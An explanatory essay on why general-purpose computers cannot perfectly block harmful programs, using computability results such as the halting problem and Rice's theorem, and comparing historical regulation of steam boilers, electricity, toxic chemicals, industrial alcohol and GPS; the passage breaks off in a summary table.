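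"Spyware" is also too broad a word. Many locked devices check each program for a digital signature, a code that only the approving company can produce, and refuse to run programs without one. This restricts the owner without necessarily reporting anything to anyone. A restriction can also be harmful when it is built into the hardware. Zittrain (2008) pointed out in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* that North Korean law requires radios that can receive only the official stations.

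Doctorow later moved from objecting to locks towards asking who controls them. In the 2012 talk he supported the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that can help a computer check its own software, but only if owners decide what to trust. He also accepted that there was a credible case for outside control of aeroplanes and nuclear reactors, and probably of self-driving cars, although he thought outside control of cars would make people less safe.

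In the 2011 talk he also said that "we don't have cars anymore, we have computers we ride in". In many new cars, hands-free calling is largely software that links the driver's phone to the car's microphone and speakers. A carmaker can still leave it out, but if drivers could load any software they liked, some would put it back. So his own example, a ban on hands-free calling, stays simple in a modern car partly because the carmaker has already locked the car's computer.

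### What locked devices gain and lose

Computers that refuse some programs are still worth having to many people, who have bought them in enormous numbers. Americans spent $5.8 billion on games for consoles and portable players in 2003 and $1.2 billion on games for PCs, although Zittrain cautioned that piracy probably made PC gaming look smaller than it was. The iPhone, also a locked device, later became one of the best-selling products ever made. Open machines have sometimes won too, as when PCs with word-processing software replaced the dedicated word processors that offices used to buy.

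Zittrain called a technology "generative" if large numbers of unconnected people can use it to produce things its makers never planned. Such a technology has to make hard jobs easier, adapt to many tasks, and be easy to learn and obtain. An information appliance runs only the programs its maker or seller chooses. It may be as powerful and adaptable as a PC inside, but outsiders need permission to create new uses for it.

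The main gain is security. In 2004 malicious software called Sasser infected more than half a million computers in three days. If owners can install anything on a machine, careless owners can install something harmful. Windows warned people when it could not verify a program's publisher and asked whether they still wanted to run it, but most had no way of knowing whether it was safe. With an appliance, they don't have to make that decision. Its maker also knows what people will do with it, so the maker can make it as dependable as a refrigerator.

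The loss is harder to see, because it consists largely of things that never get invented. Apple's iTunes software once let people stream their music to others over the internet, but Apple then released an update that limited streaming to the owner's local network. Zittrain thought the feature might have helped podcasts to spread, but nobody can know. He argued that buyers undervalue such possibilities when they choose between a safe device and an open one. If he is right, strong sales of a locked device show that it does what buyers want today, but they are poor evidence of what society gives up.

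Locked and open machines can also support each other. The founders of Skype, an early internet telephone service, distributed their program to ordinary PCs without asking a phone company, and planned a dedicated Skype phone only after the program had succeeded. Zittrain suggested computers with a "safe" mode for trusted programs and an "experimental" mode for everything else, so that owners could have some protection and still choose what to run. A law requiring a lock on every computer would remove the open machines on which a service like Skype can start.

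### The price of the lock

Many locked devices are what Zittrain called "tethered": they stay in contact with their makers, who can change them after the sale. A toaster stays a toaster because its maker has no practical way to alter it in people's homes, but a company can change a tethered device overnight. Just before the 2001 Super Bowl, the satellite broadcaster DirecTV sent out a signal that disabled receivers whose owners had tampered with them to get its channels.

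Courts can use the same connection. TiVo sued EchoStar, a satellite television company, for copying its patented recording technology. In 2006 a Texas court gave EchoStar 30 days to switch off recording in all but 192,708 of the millions of offending boxes that customers already had. An appeal put the order on hold, and EchoStar had not disabled any by the time Zittrain wrote in 2008. If the order had taken effect, the company could have obeyed it by sending a software update, and the boxes would still have shown live television.

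Doctorow said lawmakers wrongly expect to be able to remove features from computers in this way, but on a tethered box it would have worked. The rule of thumb that he thought the PC had made useless becomes reliable again once a company controls what the machine runs. His argument therefore cannot depend on the claim about kinds, since an EchoStar box that no longer recorded would have been a worse box, whatever anyone called it. It also cannot depend only on the claim that nobody can cut out a use cleanly. That claim explains why a general-purpose computer needs a lock at all, but companies have sold many locked computers that work well.

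The argument depends on the claim that whoever controls the lock can block far more than the law originally required, and can be made to use it for other purposes. According to Zittrain, companies have reconfigured car navigation systems at the demand of law enforcement to eavesdrop on the people inside. A ban on built-in car phones gives nobody comparable power over the driver.

The argument therefore depends on how much harm a removal does, which varies from case to case. An order to remove one app from a phone that already runs only approved apps adds little to the company's power, though it does teach governments to use that power. A law against one program on ordinary PCs would do much more harm, because somebody would first have to lock the PCs. Zittrain (2009), in *Law and Technology*, described the decades in which anyone could reprogram a mainstream computer as an anomaly. The "iron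 law" that Doctorow invoked concerns what the circuits can do, and it does not guarantee that companies and governments will keep letting owners use them freely.

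## Why a general-purpose computer cannot be built to run every program except the harmful ones

Doctorow remarked that ideas like "Turing complete" and "end-to-end" mean nothing to most people. A Turing-complete computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. Doctorow therefore claims that nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except the harmful ones. Mathematicians have proved this, but only for filters that never make a mistake. The end-to-end principle of network design supports a looser version of the claim about the internet.

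### One machine that can imitate all the others

*On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes a very simple machine. It has a fixed number of internal states and a paper tape divided into squares, which it scans one at a time. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table of rules gives what to print or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. One of Turing's examples needs only four states to print 010101... forever.

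Turing then showed how to write any such table as a row of letters, and the letters as digits, so that each machine has a number. The number for the machine that prints 010101 has 47 digits. Another machine can read such a number from its tape like any other data.

Turing's universal machine starts with a description of another machine on its tape. It keeps a record of what the other machine's state and tape would be. At each step it looks up the rule that applies and updates the record, so it prints whatever the other machine would have printed. Its own rules stay the same whichever machine it imitates. According to *Universality and uncomputability* (2019), a chapter of a computer science textbook, a universal machine can imitate machines far more complicated than itself, and one exists with fewer than 25 states. Turing concluded in 1948 that engineers no longer had to build a new machine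 for each job, because people in an office could write a program instead.

A computer has no single part that an engineer could remove to stop it running spreadsheets. The engineer could delete an instruction that spreadsheets use, but if the remaining instructions are still Turing complete, a programmer can rebuild the missing one from them, and the spreadsheet will run again, perhaps more slowly. To prevent that, the engineer would have to remove so much that the machine was no longer universal, leaving something like a pocket calculator. Anyone who wants to keep a general-purpose computer and still block some programs therefore has to inspect the programs.

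### The halting problem

The textbook gives the example of an app store whose staff inspect apps and would want to know, at a minimum, that an app will not get stuck in an endless loop. Checking this for every app would mean solving the halting problem, which is to decide, given any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. No program can do this correctly in every case.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing Prove the Undecidability of the Halting Problem?*, set out the usual proof. Suppose somebody has written a perfect halting checker. A programmer could then use it inside a new program, *q*, which takes the text of any program *p* as input. *q* uses the checker to find out whether *p* would stop if given its own text. If *p* would stop, *q* loops forever; otherwise, *q* stops at once.

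When *q* is run on its own text, it loops forever if the checker reports that it will stop, and stops if the checker reports that it will loop. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

The proof is short. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey published a version in a 1965 letter to a journal, explaining that Turing had told him a proof in a railway carriage in 1953 but that he had soon forgotten the details.

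In 1952 Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument that no program can solve the halting problem, which Martin Davis named in 1958. Textbooks often credit the result to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not appear there and that Turing meant his machines to run for ever. Turing proved something closer to Doctorow's subject, that no machine can work out, from the description of an arbitrary machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. A copyright filter has to answer the same question about a file instead of a symbol.

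Even very short programs can be hard to judge. The textbook gives a program of about ten lines that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Determining whether the program ever stops would mean settling Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and was still unsolved when the chapter appeared.

### Rice's theorem and the forbidden file

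*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) extended the result from halting to almost everything a program might do. In modern terms, if a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

Rice's theorem applies only to properties of what a program does, not how its text looks. The textbook compares two programs that double a number, one by multiplying it by 2 and the other by adding 2 over and over. For any property the theorem covers, both programs have it or neither does. The theorem does not cover whether a program's text contains the letter *k*, which anyone can check by reading it.

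Let *F* be a forbidden file, such as a pirated film. The property is "for some input, this program prints *F*". Suppose a company sells a checker that takes the text of any program and always returns the right answer. Its customers could use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program *P* and any input *x*, and suppose somebody wants to know whether *P* stops on *x*.
2. Write a new program, *T*, which ignores its own input and has two instructions: run *P* on *x*, discarding anything *P* prints, and then print *F*.
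3. Give the text of *T* to the checker. Nobody has to run *T*.
4. If *P* stops on *x*, then *T* would reach its second instruction and print *F*, so the checker returns "yes".
5. If *P* never stops on *x*, then *T* would never get past its first instruction, so the checker returns "no".
6. The result therefore shows whether *P* stops on *x*. No program can find that out in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

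*T* has to discard what *P* prints because *P* might print *F* itself and then run for ever, which would make step 5 wrong.

The same proof works for other properties. If a program that only loops lacks the property, *T* can finish by imitating a program that has it, instead of printing *F*. If a program that only loops has the property, as with "never prints *F*", *T* should finish by imitating a program that lacks it, and the two answers swap.

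The company could not separate harmful programs from harmless ones by blocking every program with *F* in its text. *T* has to contain a copy of *F*, so this rule would block *T* even when *P* never stops and *F* never comes out. It would also block a copyright scanner that stores *F* only for comparison, and it would miss a program that stores *F* in scrambled form.

Rice's paper also implies that confirming that a program can print *F* is easier than confirming that it never will. A tester could run the program on every possible input, a few steps of each in turn, and would eventually see *F* if any input produces it. But if *F* has not appeared after a year, it might still appear later. Some programs can easily be shown never to print *F*, but no method can show this for every program that never prints it.

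Real bans are usually harder to apply than this one, because *F* is a definite file. Whether copying a film is piracy depends on who has a licence, which can't be determined by studying the program, so even a perfect checker for *F* would not identify piracy perfectly.

### What filters can still do

Rice's theorem applies to a checker that accepts any program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. A designer who gives up one of these requirements has many options. Rice noted that special methods would exist for particular functions.

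A computer can be restricted to programs on an approved list, as many locked phones and consoles are. The theorem does not apply to this restriction because the check is on a program's text or signature. Developers can also write a program so that they can prove what it does, and an approver could require the proof. According to the textbook, few programs had such proofs in 2019, and even deciding what to prove is often difficult. An approved list also blocks harmless programs until somebody approves them. Approvers also have to watch for programs that run other programs. A web browser, for example, runs code from any site its user visits, so approving one lets in much of the code that the list would otherwise block.

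Other systems check permissions while a program runs. Each time the program tries to open a file, use the camera or send data, the operating system can allow or refuse it. To stop *F*, the system could compare each finished output with *F* and release it only if the two differ. This would work every time without contradicting Rice's theorem, because the system never has to judge a program in advance. But it would stop only *F*, so a copy with one character changed would get through. Filters that recognise known files have the same weakness. Their designers can loosen the match to catch altered copies, but the filters will then also catch innocent files that look similar.

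Time limits also help. Anyone can find out whether a program prints *F* within a million steps on a given input by running it for that long, even though no method can tell for every program whether it will ever print *F*. Memory limits have a similar effect. A machine with a fixed length of tape has a finite number of possible configurations, and if it repeats one, it is in a loop.

Finally, we can accept a detector that makes some errors. The halting proof shows how a programmer who has the code of any halting detector can write a program that the detector will misjudge. The textbook does this in a few lines for a crude detector that assumes any program containing a loop will never stop. Every detector therefore misjudges some programs, but the theorem doesn't establish how many of the programs people actually run are among them. Researchers have argued that similar theoretical limits apply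 to filters on language models.

### Cost and disguise on real computers

The halting problem is solvable in principle for every real computer, because real computers have finite memory, unlike Turing's machines, which have unlimited tape. A computer with *n* bits of memory and no new input can be in at most 2^*n* different states, so an inspector could run any program until it either stopped or repeated a state, which would prove that it never stops.

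In practice, an inspector cannot check every possible state of a computer's memory. Just 300 bits have about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and even a cheap phone has billions of bits. Inspectors have cleverer methods that work well on many ordinary programs, but an author who wants to evade them can scramble the code to make it much harder to analyse. The author can also have the program download its harmful instructions after it has passed inspection, so that the inspector never sees them. The difficulty of inspection therefore depends on the program and on how determined its author is to hide something.

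Doctorow's slogan is right about perfect general filters. He said that "we don't know how" to build such a computer, which leaves open that somebody might learn, but Rice's theorem means that no one can write a perfect filter for programs in general. The theorem does not support his further claim that banning programs would be "wholly ineffective". In terms of the earlier cost test, it shows that nobody can guarantee to block all of the misuse (*b* = 100%) at no loss to anyone else (*c* = 0), whatever programs people write. We would have to test a particular filter to find out whether it could block 90% of the misuse while depriving honest users of 1% of the benefit.

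### Why a 99% accurate detector raises mostly false alarms

An imperfect filter can look better than it is when what it detects is rare. Suppose people send one million jobs to machines fitted with such a filter, and 100 of the jobs are harmful. The filter catches 99% of the harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful jobs | 99 | 1 | 100 |
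| Harmless jobs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| **All jobs** | **10,098** | **989,902** | **1,000,000** |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged jobs are harmful, or about one in 102. The detector is rarely wrong about any one job, but there are so many harmless jobs that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the harmful jobs it catches. For even half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless job in 10,100.

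Whether these numbers are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the machine refuses to run the job, 9,999 people cannot do something legal. If a person spends five minutes checking each flagged job, the work takes about 840 hours, or eight and a half hours for each harmful job found. That would be far too much time to spend on pirated songs, but a government might willingly spend it to stop 99 bombs. A second detector with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about 100 and still catch 98 of the harmful jobs, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. They probably would not, since a harmless bracket that is enough like a gun part to set off one detector may well set off the other.

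The 99% figure is also likely to fall once people know about the detector, because they can alter a rejected job and resubmit it. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 69 attempts would give someone a better than even chance of success. A system that recorded refusals could flag such a person much sooner, but it would have to keep records on everyone else too.

### The end-to-end principle

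*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) makes a parallel claim about networks. It argues that a network should leave a function to the programs at either end if only those programs have the knowledge to perform it completely and correctly. The network can sometimes help by doing part of the job, but only to speed it up.

The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is sending a file from one computer to another without damage. The network might lose part of the file, but a disk could also misread it, a program could copy it badly, or one of the computers could crash. Even a perfect network would prevent only some of these faults. The receiving program therefore has to read the finished copy back from its disk, calculate a checksum (a short number computed from the contents) and compare it with the sender's. With that check in place, the network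 doesn't need to be perfect.

Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assumed that their files were safe because their network checked data on every hop between the computers that relayed it. But the network did not check data while it was in a relay's memory, and one relay had a fault that swapped two bytes there about once in every million bytes. The fault damaged parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old printouts.

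Building a function into the network also imposes it on everyone. If the network holds up a phone call to resend damaged sound, the delay disrupts the conversation. The callers would rather hear a crackle and ask each other to repeat something. Resending is better for a recorded message, because the listener cannot ask for a repeat and a short delay does no harm. The network cannot suit both uses without information about what the sound is for.

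Doctorow gives the similar example of BitTorrent, which carries pirated films and free software in the same way. Whether a transfer is lawful depends on facts about the people at either end. An order to "fix the Internet so that it doesn't run BitTorrent" would therefore block both the films and the software.

But the end-to-end principle is a much weaker result than Rice's theorem. Saltzer and colleagues called it a guideline and "not an absolute rule", and they were writing about reliability, which the people at both ends want. Two people sharing a pirated film do not want a copyright filter, so leaving the filtering to them means that nobody does it. The 1984 paper describes a similar case, in which a network might automatically encrypt everything to stop a misbehaving user or program from deliberately sending out information that should stay inside.

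Users can encrypt their traffic so that network filters cannot read it. The authorities can respond by blocking addresses or targeting the tools people use to get round the blocks. According to Doctorow, the Stop Online Piracy Act would have banned Tor, which hides whom a user is communicating with, and DNSSEC, which protects the internet's address book from tampering, because both could defeat its blocking measures. He also said that the film studios' trade association had argued in a memo it circulated that the law would probably work, since Syria, China and Uzbekistan used the same measures successfully. He was mocking the studios, but if the memo was right, imperfect network filters can still be effective, at least for governments willing to go that far.

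## How steam, electricity, chemicals, alcohol and satellite navigation were regulated

Rice's theorem is about programs, and nothing in mathematics rules out altering a boiler or a barrel of alcohol so that it serves some uses and not others. Governments have regulated physical technologies with many uses for nearly two centuries, mostly through rules about hazards, companies or purposes, but they tried to alter the technology itself in this way for industrial alcohol and satellite navigation.

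### Steamboats and boilers

In the 1830s steam drove mills, pumps, locomotives and boats. Congress regulated the boats because their boilers kept killing passengers. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of 3,270 deaths across the United States between 1816 and 1848. Some states had passed inspection laws from 1826 on, but according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these had almost no effect because they covered only travel within each state. In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, killing more than 150 people, and Congress passed the first federal safety regulation that summer.

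The 1838 act was weak. Owners had to have their boilers inspected twice a year, but the act did not specify what an inspector should check, and an inspector's only income was the $5 the owner paid for each visit. Looking at a boiler also reveals little about its strength. The act treated any explosion as evidence of negligence, which should have helped victims sue, but few did, partly because many owners could not afford to pay damages.

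Congress tried again in 1852, requiring federal inspectors to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler usually leaks or splits under this test instead of exploding. Working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch, and engineers and pilots needed licences. To enforce the rules, Congress forbade officials to issue papers to a passenger steamboat until it complied.

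Each boat also needed safety valves, one of them in a locked case so that an engineer in a hurry could not hold it shut to raise more steam. The act therefore required a lock against the user, like the ones Doctorow objected to on computers. But the lock on a valve can only limit pressure, and nobody could later have used it to control what cargo the boat carried.

Langlois and colleagues combined records of explosions with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled on the Mississippi, the Ohio and the other western rivers. The figures below are averages of their yearly rates.

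| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–37 | 22.5 | 221 |
| 1839–47 | 9.9 | 79 |
| 1848–52 | 8.2 | 105 |
| 1853–60 | 2.3 | 28 |

Travel had been getting safer since the 1820s, as mechanics learned to build better boilers. Once the three economists allowed for that trend, the 1838 act had no measurable effect, although the figures above, taken alone, suggest that it cut explosions by more than half. The 1852 act did have a measurable effect. If the earlier trend had continued, there would have been about 2.7 times as many explosions per mile between 1853 and 1860 as there were. This ratio fell from more than four in 1853 to 1.7 in 1860 because the earlier trend was also downward.

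The act may not explain all of that gap. Most boilers exploded at or near a dock, where the engine and the pump it drove stopped, which let the water run low. In the years just before 1852, many owners fitted a separate pump that kept working while the boat stood still. Langlois and colleagues also found a weaker break in the figures when they assumed the law had begun in 1854 or 1856. They suggest, reasonably, that federal research may have done more for safety than the rules did, though their statistics do not test this. In the 1830s the Treasury had paid scientists to blow up test boilers in a quarry, and the scientists disproved the popular theory that boilers exploded because water inside them turned into hydrogen.

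The raw death counts are rough too. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* says seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the act, while the rates from Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852. Accidents in the east may explain part of the difference. In *The New Steamboat Law*, a letter in Scientific American, a campaigner for the act claimed that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in its first seven months. The same rates imply about ten deaths there in 1853, crew included, so the claim was at least close to the truth.

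In 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people, most of them Union soldiers on their way home from Confederate prisons. According to the trade magazine Design World, businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company a year later, which stood to lose money whenever a boiler it had approved exploded. Factory boilers, which the steamboat acts had never covered, came under strict rules much later. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state wrote detailed rules for boilers. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a model code that other states adopted.

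These rules all dealt with intrinsic hazard. A boiler that can hold its pressure is safer whether it is in a shoe factory or a hospital, so an inspector could ignore what the steam was for.

### Electricity

Electricity has even more uses than steam, and no country covers them all with one set of rules. American rules apply to building wiring, electrical appliances, and the companies that sell power.

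Fire insurers did much of the early work on electrical safety, since they paid when bad wiring burned a building down. In 1894 they began funding a testing laboratory in Chicago, now known as UL, and in 1897 insurers, engineers and electricians agreed on the National Electrical Code. The code becomes law only where a state or city adopts it, often with changes, and a local inspector then checks new wiring against it.

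The code works without anyone knowing what a customer will do with the electricity. A thin wire overheats if it carries too much current, so the code matches each thickness of wire to a fuse or circuit breaker. An ordinary 15-amp circuit in an American house needs copper wire about 1.6 millimetres thick, and the breaker cuts the supply if the current stays too high, whether the customer has plugged in too many heaters or too many lamps. Since the 1970s the code has also required a more sensitive switch in places such as bathrooms. This switch compares the current flowing out with the current flowing back, and cuts the power within a fraction of a second if about five thousandths of an amp is missing, because that current may be passing through somebody's body.

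Testing laboratories assess appliances one type at a time, since a hairdryer has to withstand conditions that would be irrelevant to a freezer. Electricity is general-purpose, but each appliance has a specific use, so ordinary product rules apply to appliances.

The effect of electrical rules is harder to measure than that of steamboat rules, because cities adopted the code at different times while the share of American homes with electricity rose from about a third in 1920 to about two-thirds in 1930. Safety campaigners credit the bathroom switch with helping to halve electrocutions at home since the 1970s, but appliances and wiring were also improving in other ways.

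Utility regulation, by contrast, is meant to control monopolies. Running several companies' wires down the same street makes little sense, so a utility tends to be a monopoly that could charge whatever it liked. New York and Wisconsin set up commissions in 1907 to regulate prices and service, other states followed, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal commission power over wholesale electricity sales between states. A commission can require a utility to serve a casino at a fair price without judging how the casino uses the electricity.

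Manufacturers and police have occasionally taken an interest in how electricity was used. George Westinghouse did not want his company's generators used for executions, but supporters of the electric chair bought some second-hand, and New York used one to kill a prisoner in 1890. A century later, police suspected a man in Oregon of growing cannabis under lamps and used his electricity bills as part of the evidence for a search warrant. The case reached the Supreme Court as *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) because agents had also scanned the house with a thermal camera. An electricity meter can therefore help police trace a user, much as a number plate does.

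### Toxic chemicals

Nobody can make chlorine that disinfects water but does not burn lungs. Many other poisons have the same problem. According to *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, a fact sheet from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), industry uses large amounts of phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, both of which armies have used as weapons, but has virtually no use for the nerve agent sarin. The OPCW oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997.

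The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts toxic chemicals according to their purpose. Under Article II, as the OPCW publishes it, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are: peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone, such as using toxic rocket fuel for thrust; and law enforcement.

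The clause about types and quantities makes a ban on intentions workable, because inspectors cannot observe intentions but can measure how much of a chemical someone holds. A laboratory that tests gas masks might justify holding a few grams of sarin, but no explanation could justify ten tonnes in a warehouse. The clause helps less with chlorine, since a water company may have good reason to hold many tonnes.

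A chemical's legal status can change with its use. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* gives the example of tear gas, which police may use against rioters but soldiers may not use as a method of warfare. OPCW has confirmed that samples from the battlefield in Ukraine contained CS, a common tear gas.

Three lists, called schedules, support the ban. Negotiators divided chemicals among them broadly by how dangerous each chemical is and how much industry needs it, according to *Fundamental Provisions* by NACWC, the Indian authority that applies the treaty. The schedules determine what companies must declare and which plants inspectors visit, but a chemical can count as a weapon without being listed. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, as OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* points out. Governments also add their own rules. In Britain, anyone who wants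 to make, hold or use certain very toxic chemicals needs a licence, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*.

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Only 11 of the sites handled the most restricted chemicals, and 130 made other substances but could perhaps have switched to making weapons.

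The same statement discusses a case that a list of chemicals alone would have missed. In February 2026 five European governments announced that somebody had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Chemists have made it since the 1990s in the hope of finding new painkillers, but gave up on using it as a drug because a useful dose was too close to a deadly one. The OPCW did not investigate the death, but its director-general confirmed that any use of the toxin to kill would make it a chemical weapon, whether it came from a frog or a laboratory.

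The treaty has a strong record on declared stockpiles. NACWC puts the amount destroyed at 72,304 tonnes, which is everything that eight countries had declared, and the last American rocket was destroyed in July 2023. The treaty has worked less well on weapons that governments don't declare. Syria joined in 2013, but OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that one of its military helicopters dropped a gas cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people. By March 2026 inspectors had resolved only 7 of 26 problems with Syria's declarations. When they went to examine 75 suspicious cylinders at a base near Aleppo that January, they learned that somebody had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier. There has been some progress since the government in Damascus changed. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical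 Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs in August.

### Industrial alcohol

Ethanol dissolves varnish and perfume, kills germs and burns as fuel. It also makes people drunk. Governments tax drinks heavily but do not want to tax varnish at the same rate, so they let manufacturers buy ethanol tax-free if it is first made undrinkable, a process called denaturing. The American tax agency, TTB, approves an additive if it makes the alcohol unfit to drink, protects the tax revenue and still suits the buyer's intended product.

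Those aims conflict because an additive that makes alcohol undrinkable, such as kerosene, would also make perfume unsellable. American law therefore allows two grades. Completely denatured alcohol is so foul that anyone may buy it without a permit. Specially denatured alcohol contains milder additives chosen for a particular trade. These are easier to remove, so buyers need a permit and must account for what they use.

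When Prohibition made alcoholic drinks illegal in 1920, denaturing, a tax measure that used additives to make industrial alcohol undrinkable, became a way to stop people drinking. This was much harder, since bootleggers could now make fortunes by stealing industrial alcohol and paying chemists to distil the additives out. The Treasury estimated that thieves were taking 60 million gallons a year by the mid-1920s, according to an article quoted in Isegoria's *How the U.S. government poisoned drinkers during Prohibition* (2010).

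The government responded by adding more poison. TIME reports that the formula introduced in 1927 called for 4 parts of methanol, 2.25 of pyridine bases and 0.5 of benzene for every 100 parts of alcohol. Methanol, or wood alcohol, tastes much like ordinary alcohol but can blind or kill. Officials expected people to stop drinking once they heard about it, although they already knew that people drank poisoned alcohol. The Saturday Evening Post's *Would the Government Deliberately Poison 10,000 Prohibition Violators?* (2019) reports that 98% of the 480,000 gallons of bootleg liquor seized in New York in 1926 contained poisonous additives. That Christmas, a bad batch sent some 60 people to the city's Bellevue Hospital, and at least 23 died within days.

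Charles Norris, New York's chief medical examiner, said the government bore moral responsibility for the deaths. Wayne Wheeler of the Anti-Saloon League, which had campaigned for Prohibition, replied that anyone who drank industrial alcohol was "a deliberate suicide". The League had also lobbied to take the word "poison" off the containers.

The number of deaths is uncertain. Ravenna (2025), in *Americans knew their booze was poisoned—and drank it anyway*, repeats the usual figure of more than 10,000 by 1933. The Saturday Evening Post traces that figure to a book by Edward Behr and says nobody seems to know how it was calculated. The magazine also gives 400 deaths for 1926 and 700 for 1927, but doesn't make clear whether these figures cover the whole country or only New York. Bootleggers bear some of the blame, because they sold the poisoned alcohol as safe. But the cost test for changing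 a tool leaves out injuries to people who continue to misuse it, and here those injuries killed hundreds of people a year.

The federal National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement reviewed the whole effort in its *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931). In the chapter reproduced in Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy's *Enforcement*, the commissioners conceded that a skilled chemist could recover drinkable alcohol from almost any mixture. Most of the leakage came from specially denatured alcohol, which the government could not withdraw without shutting down many honest businesses. The official estimate of leakage for the year to June 1930 was still 9 million proof gallons (a proof gallon is a gallon of spirit that is 50% alcohol).

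The commissioners thought that diversion had fallen since 1926, partly because of better permits. But as with OxyContin, closing one source had moved much of the demand to another, in this case illegal stills. Officials had seized 2,375 stills in 1913, and by 1929 they were seizing more than twelve times as many.

Denaturing continued after Prohibition ended in 1933. In the current American regulations, eCFR's *Formula No. 1* requires four gallons of methanol for every 100 of alcohol, the same proportion as in 1927, plus another additive such as denatonium benzoate, which is extremely bitter. But anyone who wants a drink can now buy one legally, so few people will pay a chemist to purify industrial alcohol just to avoid the tax on liquor, and hardly anyone will risk blindness to do so. Denaturing persists because it has returned to its original, more modest purpose of protecting that tax.

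### Satellite navigation

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) to guide its own forces, and let civilians use a separate, simpler signal. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its position, and a receiver calculates its own location from how long the signals from several satellites took to arrive. Civilian receivers turned out to be accurate enough to worry the Pentagon, since an enemy could use one to steer a missile. From 1990, under a policy called Selective Availability, the military added small, changing errors to the civilian signal, mainly by disturbing the satellites' clocks. Military receivers had a key that let them cancel the errors, but civilian receivers were accurate only to within about 100 metres.

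Selective Availability distinguished between users only by whether they held a key. Without one, a hiker or a ship's captain lost as much accuracy as a missile. Engineers soon found a way to correct the errors. They put a receiver at a precisely known position, measured how far off its GPS reading was, and broadcast the correction. Any receiver nearby had nearly the same error and could subtract it. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for shipping, accurate to within 10 metres, so one part of the government was paying to correct errors that another part was introducing. During the Gulf War of 1991, the Pentagon switched the errors off because it was short of military receivers and its soldiers were using civilian ones.

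President Bill Clinton ended the policy of deliberately adding errors to civilian GPS signals in May 2000, and accuracy improved overnight to between 10 and 20 metres. By then the military had shown that it could deny GPS to an enemy in one region and leave it working elsewhere. In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to add the errors.

The limits on receivers have lasted longer. An earlier American export rule covered receivers designed to work both above 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometres) and at 1,000 knots or more. Manufacturers who didn't want to apply for a licence programmed their products to stop giving a position under those conditions. Almost no customers noticed, because airliners fly lower and at roughly half that speed. The exceptions were mostly hobbyists who flew weather balloons. Some manufacturers had made their receivers stop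 working at either limit instead of only when both were exceeded, so a slow-moving balloon at 30 kilometres lost its position.

The United States and the EU both apply the present rule, which comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 countries that try to limit the spread of missiles. The rule has no altitude limit and covers any receiver made for the missiles on the regime's list, as well as receivers designed or modified for airborne use that can give a position at more than 600 metres per second (2,160 kilometres an hour). It also covers airborne receivers that can decrypt secure government signals or are specially built to resist jamming, with exceptions for civil services. Exporting any of these receivers requires a licence, so companies that build satellites, which travel at more than 7,000 metres per second, can still buy receivers that work in orbit.

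It is difficult to know whether the rule has stopped any missiles. The format of the civilian signal is public, so a competent engineering team can build a receiver without the limit, and hobbyists have written free software that performs most of a receiver's functions. The rule probably makes a government's serious missile programme somewhat slower and more expensive, and is a greater obstacle to a small group that has to buy its parts.

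### When taking out a use worked

| Technology | Target of the rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | Boilers and the people running them | Yearly pressure tests, locked valves, licences | Death rate down by about three-quarters after 1852, partly through an existing trend |
| Electricity | Wiring, appliances, utilities | Codes, laboratory tests, price control | Probably much safer, but no clean comparison |
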